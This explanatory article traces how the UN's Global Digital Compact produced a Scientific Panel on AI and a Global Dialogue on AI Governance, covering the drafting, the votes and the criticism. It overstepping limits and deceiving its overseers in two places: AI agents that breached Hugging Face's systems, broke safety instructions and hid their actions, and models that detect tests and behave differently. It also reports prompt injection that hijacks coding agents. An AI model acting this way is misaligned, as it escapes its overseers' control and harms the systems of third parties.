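# The UN Summit of the Future and the AI commitments of the Global Digital Compact

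## How the Summit of the Future came to include promises on AI

The Summit of the Future was a United Nations meeting of world leaders in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024, held just as the UN General Assembly was opening its 79th session (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). On the first morning, the UN's member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement of 56 actions on development, peace and security, technology, young people and the reform of international institutions. Its two annexes are a Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact ("the Compact"), which sets out governments' shared aims for digital technology. In the Compact's fifth and last objective, on artificial intelligence (AI), governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI, start a global dialogue on governing it, and help developing countries build the means to use it.

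### Where the ideas came from

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the summit in *Our Common Agenda*, a report that the United Nations published in September 2021. Its purpose was to agree on rules in areas where they were "nascent or require updating". One track would produce a digital compact, which built on the work of a panel on digital cooperation that he had convened and that reported in 2019. AI got a single sentence, after internet access, online rights and personal data: the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to keep it in line with shared global values.

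The same report has a separate passage on existential risk, and technology "gone awry" is one of its examples of a possible global crisis. Guterres's general remedies there were a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures that would start automatically in any sufficiently large crisis.

By May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, AI took up far more room. Guterres's fifth policy brief for the summit, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact*, contained a much more ambitious list:

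- a joint research effort by governments and industry to make AI systems safe, interpretable and "aligned with human values"
- a possible rule that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance and alignment
- a fund for research on existential risks from ungoverned AI, which an earlier advisory board had suggested
- a high-level advisory body on AI
- a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact

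On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said he was "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. He warned the Council of potentially catastrophic and existential risks, according to the Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence*. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body for AI, and IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* lists his three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for aviation; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research. Only the IPCC model made it into the Compact.

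Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024, three days before the summit. It made seven main recommendations, which governments took up to varying degrees.

| Recommendation of the Advisory Body | What governments put in the Compact |
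|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | A commitment to establish one |
| A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | A commitment to start one alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency |
| An exchange for AI standards | A call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| A network of capacity-building centres | Encouragement of partnerships, but no network |
| A global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options |
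| A global framework for AI data | A working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on a general digital office |

Although the two columns match, the final report cannot be the source of the Compact's panel, dialogue and fund, because all three were in the Compact's first draft in April. The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 is a more likely influence. The first function it proposed for global governance was to assess "the future directions and implications of AI", and those words appear almost unchanged in the Compact.

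The Advisory Body did not recommend an IAEA-style agency, though its members thought a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce, might become necessary if the risks grew. Governments therefore had no worked-out proposal for an agency in September 2024, and they did not draw one up themselves. They also left out the alignment research effort, the minimum share of investment and the existential-risk fund. The Digital Cooperation Forum was already missing from the compact's first draft, an omission welcomed by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

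### Drafting the Compact

Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, run UN negotiations of this kind and write the drafts. One is from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact, and those of Germany and Namibia led the talks on the Pact. The Swedish and Zambian ambassadors sent governments a plan for the talks in December 2023 and a possible structure in February 2024, according to their letter, which the United Nations (2024) published on 1 April with the first full text, the "zero draft". A first reading followed on 12 April and on 2 and 3 May, with a separate meeting for outside groups in between, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them*. Revised drafts came on 15 May and 26 June.

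The compact's description of the UN's role in supporting international AI governance changed from draft to draft. In the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), governments would have recognised the UN's "central role". The May draft, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) reproduces, changed this to "vital role". The June draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) used "critical role", and the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) of 11 July, used "important role", which governments adopted.

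The difference matters because "central" implies that other efforts should be arranged around the UN, while "important" leaves the UN as one venue among several, beside the G7, the OECD and the AI safety summits that the British government began in 2023. Another sentence was weakened in a similar way. The April draft described a chance to "establish the foundations" for international governance of AI, but from May onwards, governments would only "advance" it in ways that complement existing efforts.

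Between April and July, the UN's role went from central to important, but its scope seems to have grown. In April the role was to support AI governance, and by July it was "shaping, enabling and supporting" it. An important role in shaping the rules is arguably worth more than a central role in supporting them.

In July the co-facilitators tried to secure agreement through a "silence procedure", in which they circulate a text they consider final and set a deadline. If no government objects in time, everyone counts as having agreed. If even one objects, it has "broken silence" and there is no agreement yet. The General Assembly first used the method during the COVID-19 pandemic, and governments had 72 hours to respond, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3*. The co-facilitators sent out the text on 12 July and set a deadline of 3 p.m. on 16 July.

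The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states broke the silence by objecting to the draft, and it lists data flows across borders and military uses of technology as points of dispute. A personal blog, Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), names the EU and the Group of 77 among the objectors, which would mean that both rich and poor countries objected. Veni Markovski of ICANN told colleagues at the time that the objections reopened only the contested paragraphs and that only member states would take part in the new talks. The contested paragraphs he listed dealt with internet shutdowns and the standing of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on how the internet is run, and none was about AI.

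Outside groups that had followed the process for two years had a different complaint. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, they pointed out that the third revision, unlike the earlier ones, was not public. This shut them out just as the hardest bargaining began.

### What the main powers wanted

A few months before the summit, the United States and China had each taken an AI resolution through the General Assembly, and the two texts are good evidence of what each country wanted from the Compact. The American resolution, 78/265 of 21 March 2024, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, 78/311 of 1 July 2024, was about capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries to gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions that AI requires. The Assembly adopted both without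 a vote, and each had more than a hundred co-sponsors. The Compact includes both themes, but countries found it harder to agree on who should be in charge.

Governments recorded their positions in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), on 7 October, two weeks after the summit. The American delegate, Mr Lu, was proud to have supported the Compact but warned against duplicating AI work done elsewhere. He said that nothing in the text mandated a UN office on AI and that the United States "does not support such a concept". The United States also interpreted every reference to technology transfer as meaning voluntary transfer.

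China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to keep the "leading role" in AI governance. He wanted universally recognised rules and a mechanism in which all countries take part equally, and he objected to governance by "a small circle or small block", fairly clearly meaning the G7 and similar groups. Governments had already agreed by then to call the UN's role "important", so Fu was asking for more than China had won.

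The EU was closer to the US position on institutions and put more weight on human rights. Its delegate wanted human rights and a voice for non-governmental groups built into both the scientific panel and the dialogue. The EU was wary about funding and called a global AI fund "only one potential option".

For the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, the Compact was above all about development and an equal say. In *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), a collection of expert responses, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought the bloc had shown an "impressive, united front" for a more state-driven approach to digital governance. The drafts fit his account. In the May draft, governments were to recognise the "full and equal participation of all countries" in governing new technologies.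 The June draft changed this to "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", which stayed in the final text. The bloc's members got less on technology itself. In October, Egypt's delegate regretted that governments had not agreed to looser intellectual property rules that would help poorer countries build digital industries.

### Adoption and Russia's amendment

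Nobody was sure the Pact would pass. Guterres arrived with three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the outcome was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

According to the UN General Assembly's official record, *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, opened with a complaint about procedure. In 2022 the Assembly had decided that the summit's outcome should be agreed in advance by consensus. Several states had since objected under the silence procedure, so in his view there was nothing to adopt. He also claimed that delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the Pact paragraph by paragraph. In case the Assembly went ahead anyway, he proposed an amendment on behalf of Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia. It would have added the principle that the UN must not intervene in states'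 internal affairs.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. If such a motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on its substance. Mexico seconded the motion and argued that nobody had raised the Russian text during the negotiations. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that they had raised it and the drafters had ignored it.

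The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and both annexes without a vote. Some accounts confuse the two decisions. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts Pact for the Future* (2024), for example, wrongly gives 143 to 7 as the vote on the Pact itself. Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact, as its state news agency TASS reported.

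Vershinin had a point about the rule, since a text that several states reject is hard to call agreed in advance. His description of the talks is less convincing, at least for the Compact, which went through readings in April and May and was rewritten several times. The motion that stopped him came from Africa, which weakens his claim to be protecting the global South from the West.

### What the text commits governments to

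The Pact is General Assembly resolution 79/1. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states in international law, so no government can take another to court for ignoring it. On 7 October the American delegate said that, as his government read the texts, neither the Pact nor the annexes gave states new legal rights or duties or changed existing ones. Vershinin agreed, calling the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that".

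Inside the UN, though, a resolution has practical force. The Assembly can give tasks to its own president and to the Secretary-General, and it did so here. That is why the AI promises most likely to lead to something were those with a named official and a date. In Objective 5 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* governments undertook to:

- establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN
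- start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and other interested groups
- have the Assembly's president appoint co-facilitators, by September 2025, to negotiate the terms of both
- have the Secretary-General propose voluntary ways to finance capacity-building, in the same period
- support training, open models, shared data and affordable computing power for developing countries
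- encourage compatible AI standards, and AI that respects the world's languages and cultures

The first four commitments can visibly succeed or fail, but the last two are so general that a government could claim to be fulfilling them already. On the morning of the adoption, a UN official told the Assembly that the Secretariat could not estimate the cost of the new bodies until governments had decided how those bodies would work.

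### The military exclusion

The Compact covers only "the non-military domain". In the June draft this limit appeared in individual clauses, such as those on cybersecurity training and trustworthy AI, but the adopted text puts it in the opening statement of purpose. It therefore applies to everything that follows, including the work of the scientific panel. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 both have the same limit, so the two countries with the most advanced military AI had in effect already agreed to keep it out of these talks.

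Action 27 of the Pact itself covers military AI. Governments promise to "advance with urgency" the discussions on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision, and to aim for an instrument without prejudging its nature. On military AI more broadly, they agree only to keep assessing the risks and opportunities. Austria, which has long campaigned for a treaty on such weapons, accepted the wording. But it told the Assembly in October that it regretted how far governments had weakened the Pact's disarmament paragraphs, and that it would not treat those paragraphs as agreed language for future talks.

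Discussions on autonomous weapons take place mainly in Geneva, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its mandate was to draw up elements of an instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In 2023, Guterres had asked for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force.

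### Reactions in 2024

Civil society groups liked the Compact less as it developed. In April, Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) welcomed a "comprehensive and action-oriented" text that addressed human rights throughout. By October, Komaitis found the result "weak and vague", including on human rights, and feared that debates about the internet would move further into the UN, where non-governmental groups have less say. Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, pointed to duplication and the lack of any enforcement mechanism. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa thought the drafters had eroded the principles of equity and redress.

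The best defence of the Compact's vagueness is that the text had to be broad enough for unanimous adoption, as Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation noted. Even Gillwald allowed that agreement of any kind was perhaps a triumph given the politics of the time. This defence is fair, but it doesn't address the worry about who gets a seat in the new bodies, which the Compact left to later negotiation.

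Business featured less in the debate. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates companies on social goals, counted ten calls on technology firms in the Compact. He considered one dubious, an invitation to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks", which he read as self-regulation by an industry with little incentive to do it well. Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management, an investment firm, shared the concern and thought governments and civil society should lead on accountability. The Compact does not prevent governments from legislating, and Compere still expected it to be useful because investors who press companies on AI ethics could now all make the same demands and cite a UN text.

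The drafts could give people who worry mainly about catastrophic risk grounds for complaint. The existential-risk fund and alignment research programme proposed in 2023 never reached the zero draft. That draft did include a panel that would "provide early warning" and a dialogue that included government AI safety institutes, but the early-warning role and the mention of the institutes were gone by September. The rest of the Pact did not make up for this. Guterres had wanted an automatic Emergency Platform, but the Pact only asks him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks". The Declaration on Future Generations, as Britain's delegate stressed, imposes no obligations on anyone.

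Supporters of the Compact could reply that risk assessment remained among the panel's stated tasks, and that anything stronger would first require a credible scientific body. Some prominent researchers evidently thought the panel was worth the effort. Right after the adoption, a group led by the social scientist Alondra Nelson and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks, agreed on principles for the panel in a "Manhattan Declaration". Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament who signed it, hoped for an authority that could curb "both overly optimistic and dystopian extremes". In October 2024, governments had not yet negotiated who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what they would be allowed to say.

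## The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The Panel consists of 40 experts who review published research on AI and report on it to the UN's member states. It conducts no experiments and has no power over governments or companies. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. By the end of September it had published one report and one shorter brief.

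### From the promise to the mandate

Governments repeatedly loosened the Panel's reporting schedule as they negotiated the Compact in 2024. Under the April draft, the Panel would report every six months and give early warning of risks. The June draft made the reports yearly, and the final text in September set no frequency.

Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details in 2025, and their zero draft is dated 19 March. The most contentious question was how much say governments should have. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a bigger part in nominating experts. Developed countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more easily on keeping big technology companies at a distance.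 They also wanted UN agencies to stick to logistics, because those agencies compete with each other for money and mandates.

Each side had a decent argument. Governments tend to ignore scientific findings that don't fit their circumstances, so a panel with no link to them may go unread. But a government with influence over a report can remove whatever it finds embarrassing. The developed countries largely got their way, and Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

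The Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have insisted on a vote but chose not to. At the same meeting, it did insist on one for a fairly routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against that text.

The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which is the resolution itself:

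1. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity.
2. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer or other affiliation, and nobody on the Panel may work for the UN.
3. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members have to keep doing so after their appointment.
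4. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
5. The Panel publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary. Its co-chairs answer governments' questions in the Assembly up to twice a year.
6. The UN supports the Panel "within existing resources". Governments, companies and foundations can contribute money, but the contributions have to be public.

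The yearly report was therefore back, and the briefs could partly replace the six-monthly reports of the April 2024 draft.

In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested an expert committee with working groups, open nominations, a list of candidates from the Secretary-General, and no direct ties to industry or government. The resolution includes the working groups, the open call and the list, but members only need to disclose such ties. It is unclear how much the proposal influenced the resolution, because the researchers had adapted it to the March zero draft and may have taken some of the ideas from there.

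### The selection and the vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Panel's 40 members are 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. On 3 March 2026 they elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is an AI scientist who helped draft the Manhattan Declaration, and Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

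By then the United States had changed its position. When the list of members came before the Assembly on 12 February, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

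The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. Spain's delegate replied that AI needs governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

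The American argument is a weak objection to the Panel, which cannot regulate anything and, under the resolution, cannot prescribe policy. The argument is somewhat stronger against the Dialogue, where governments do discuss rules, although the Dialogue can't bind anyone either.

Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which might be a conflict of interest. The UN's summary of the meeting includes no direct reply. Mexico's delegate praised the care taken in the selection, but other governments had no way to check for conflicts of interest, because candidates disclose their interests to the UN and not to the public. The British delegate asked the new members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence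 and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules.

### Two other models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Guterres had named as a possible model in 2023, gives governments a much bigger role. They help choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. The experts still assess the evidence and write the reports. Oweke points out that all this review makes the reports robust but very slow to produce.

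The International AI Safety Report is closer to the Panel in subject and speed. The British government commissioned it after the AI safety summit of November 2023 and chose Bengio to chair it. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had the final say on the content.

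| | Climate panel | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Safety of advanced AI |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary | The 40 members | The experts who write it |
| Rules of procedure | Decided by all member states | Left to the Panel | Published by the British government |

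The climate panel's cycle would be too slow for AI. If one had begun when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, its report might not come out until late 2029. The AI Panel is faster, but no government has approved anything it writes, so governments can disown its work more easily than a climate summary they have approved.

In June 2026, Britain asked the co-chairs about duplication between the Panel's work and the Safety Report. Ressa replied that the Safety Report had been an important source for the Panel. So the Panel probably adds little to the science governments already had on the risks of the most advanced systems. But it can add breadth, with chapters on farming, schools and languages, and authors from places such as Burkina Faso and Cabo Verde. Its members also have a mandate from the whole General Assembly.

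### The preliminary report

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointment of its members. The co-chairs had explained their method to the Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members split into seven working groups, on topics from AI science to child safety, and anyone could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. They met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 meetings online. Each member could either sign off on the whole text or have a disagreement printed at the back. No member could veto the report, and none asked to record a dissent.

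Ressa warned that a text that 40 people must agree on drifts towards the centre. She told governments to read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reviews existing research, citing almost 400 references. Its main conclusion is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because the answers may have been in the models' training data, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

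The Panel also cites a measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This length has been doubling every four to seven months. The range is wide partly because the pace has sped up. A chart in the report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024. METR, the research group behind the measure, gave a newer figure of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

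If task length doubles every seven months, it roughly triples in a year. It grows eightfold if the doubling time is four months, and about tenfold if it is 3.6 months. The Panel's fastest estimate was already too slow within five months of publication.

Other findings concern who has AI and whom it affects:

- **Concentration:** The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025.
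- **Jobs:** Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages.
- **Schools:** In an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48%, but those pupils did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring version that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.
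- **Languages:** People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI works well in only a few. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers, has turned smallpox into syphilis and antibiotics into insecticides.
- **Children:** An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.
- **Security:** Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

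The Panel finds that no reliable methods exist for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, and that evidence of AI agents violating instructions is accumulating. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

According to the Panel, researchers can't yet tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy, and forecasts range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. They also don't know how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but there is little evidence on whether they work.

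The report contains some errors that reflect the rush. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives the actual finding, which covers only the United States and compares 2018 with 1940. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

#### No recommendations

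The Panel makes no formal recommendations. Bengio told the Assembly that recommending policies was not the Panel's role and would quickly politicise it, because such choices depend on countries' values and preferences. Governments disagreed about whether it should make recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China wanted practical ones for developing countries. India, a member of the same bloc, had just endorsed the bloc's statement but asked the Panel to avoid "policy prescription".

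In practice, the distinction is unclear. The Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that the most urgent shift is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. Most readers would call these statements advice. The Panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That may be right, but the conclusion is awkward coming from a body that the UN created and that did not compare the alternatives in any depth.

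### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach and released an unedited advance version on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the conclusions. Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. In Bengio's words, all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel is more worried that current training methods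 can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Safeguards designed today might fail against agents that understand and plan around them.

The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they also do not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think that AI systems will stay controllable. They point to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in fields such as aviation and medicine, but warn that these may not be enough. They also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between states, although the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

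Governments dropped early warning from the Panel's tasks in 2024, but the Panel issued an early warning within months of the incident, and the UN's FAQ calls the Panel an "early-warning system". The Panel can give such warnings through its briefs, though Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

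### Is the Panel independent?

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them: Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. There is a case for including such people, since companies build most of the leading systems and outsiders often can't inspect them. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but they could influence which evidence the others see. Oweke points out that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

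When the EU asked about this in June, Ressa listed the safeguards, which are sensible but operate in private. Members disclose conflicts of interest continuously, support staff have limited roles, and the Panel restricts access to its meetings and documents. If someone suspects undue influence, the members discuss it among themselves.

Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles in 2025, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. In February, Britain asked for these rules to be public. In June, it asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and the co-chairs described how they had worked but did not answer the question.

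The most detailed criticism came a week after the report, from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel asks the public to trust its members simply because they are scientists. They stress that they have no evidence of capture. At least one of the critics had supported creating the Panel, since Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended it.

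Their objections vary in strength. They ask whether governments can filter the Panel's findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary line by line. The resolution gives governments no such power, and the UN's FAQ says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". They also think the report puts catastrophic risk first and covers inequality thinly, which seems unfair because it has whole sections on languages, the AI divide and human rights. Still, the co-chairs had mentioned the environment and child safety as likely topics for briefs, and the first brief was about loss of control, Bengio's best-known concern. The incident is a good enough reason for that choice, but the Panel has not explained how it ranks topics.

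The researchers' criticism of the Panel's evidence is more convincing. The Panel criticises a system in which developers test their own products, but it also relies on developers' claims. Its account of AI's hacking abilities, for example, draws heavily on Anthropic's reports about its own model. Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to show disagreements openly and state a level of confidence for each finding. Readers currently can't tell which conclusions all 40 members held firmly and which some only tolerated.

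A separate critique in Tech Policy Press, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI as systems that "learn from experience" leaves out the people who build them. The definition does not mention them, but the chapter on concentration is largely about the power of the companies that build AI.

The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, for financial and in-kind help, and says it could not have done its work without them. It does not disclose the amounts or any conditions. This arguably falls short of the resolution, which requires voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". Tucker and colleagues would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could link a donor to a particular piece of work. The Panel will need donors for a while.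 In his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

The researchers also want a firewall between the Panel and its secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on several agencies. The UN replies that the secretariat includes staff from other agencies and does not direct the scientific work. The people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration.

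The simplest reform would be to publish the rules and each member's interests, neither of which Tucker and colleagues could find in July 2026. The climate panel keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them, while the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. All 60 experts on the EU's new scientific panel under the AI Act must publicly declare their interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The EU filled all 60 places, so this requirement does not seem to deter too many qualified people.

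## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI, but it cannot make rules. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and ended with a summary by its two chairs, not an agreement. The chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task because they must get governments to agree on priorities.

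### From safety standards to seven themes

The April 2024 draft of the Compact described a yearly meeting that would promote safety standards and include AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The June draft made it a dialogue of member states. The text governments adopted in September opened the meeting to outside groups again, but did not say how often it would be held and placed it "in the margins" of other UN events.

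Resolution 79/325 restored the yearly schedule in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, the Dialogue lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and includes a presentation of the Panel's annual report. Its seven themes are safe and trustworthy AI; capacity-building; AI's wider effects on society; compatibility between countries' approaches; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models.

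These changes weakened the safety provisions the most. The safety institutes have no reserved place, and sharing "best practices and lessons learned" has replaced the promotion of safety standards. The stated purpose is now to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. In return, governments got a forum with a fixed schedule and a wider agenda, which outside groups can attend. This is probably better than the April draft for a developing country with few AI companies of its own, but it is worse for people who worry mainly about the most advanced systems.

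### The launch

The President of the General Assembly chaired a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025 to launch the Global Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the resolution behind the Dialogue "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

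The United States had taken the opposite position a day earlier, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Security Council debate on AI that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass only a month before the debate. The following February, it voted against appointing the Panel's members.

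### The first session

The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Other counts range from 2,200 people, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to over 4,200, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Some sources say all 193 member states took part, but the summary's figures imply that at least 30 did not.

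The organisers grouped the seven themes into four discussions, as the United Nations explains on the Dialogue's website:

- AI's opportunities and its effects on society
- AI divides, which covered capacity-building and open-source models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which included the compatibility of countries' approaches
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight

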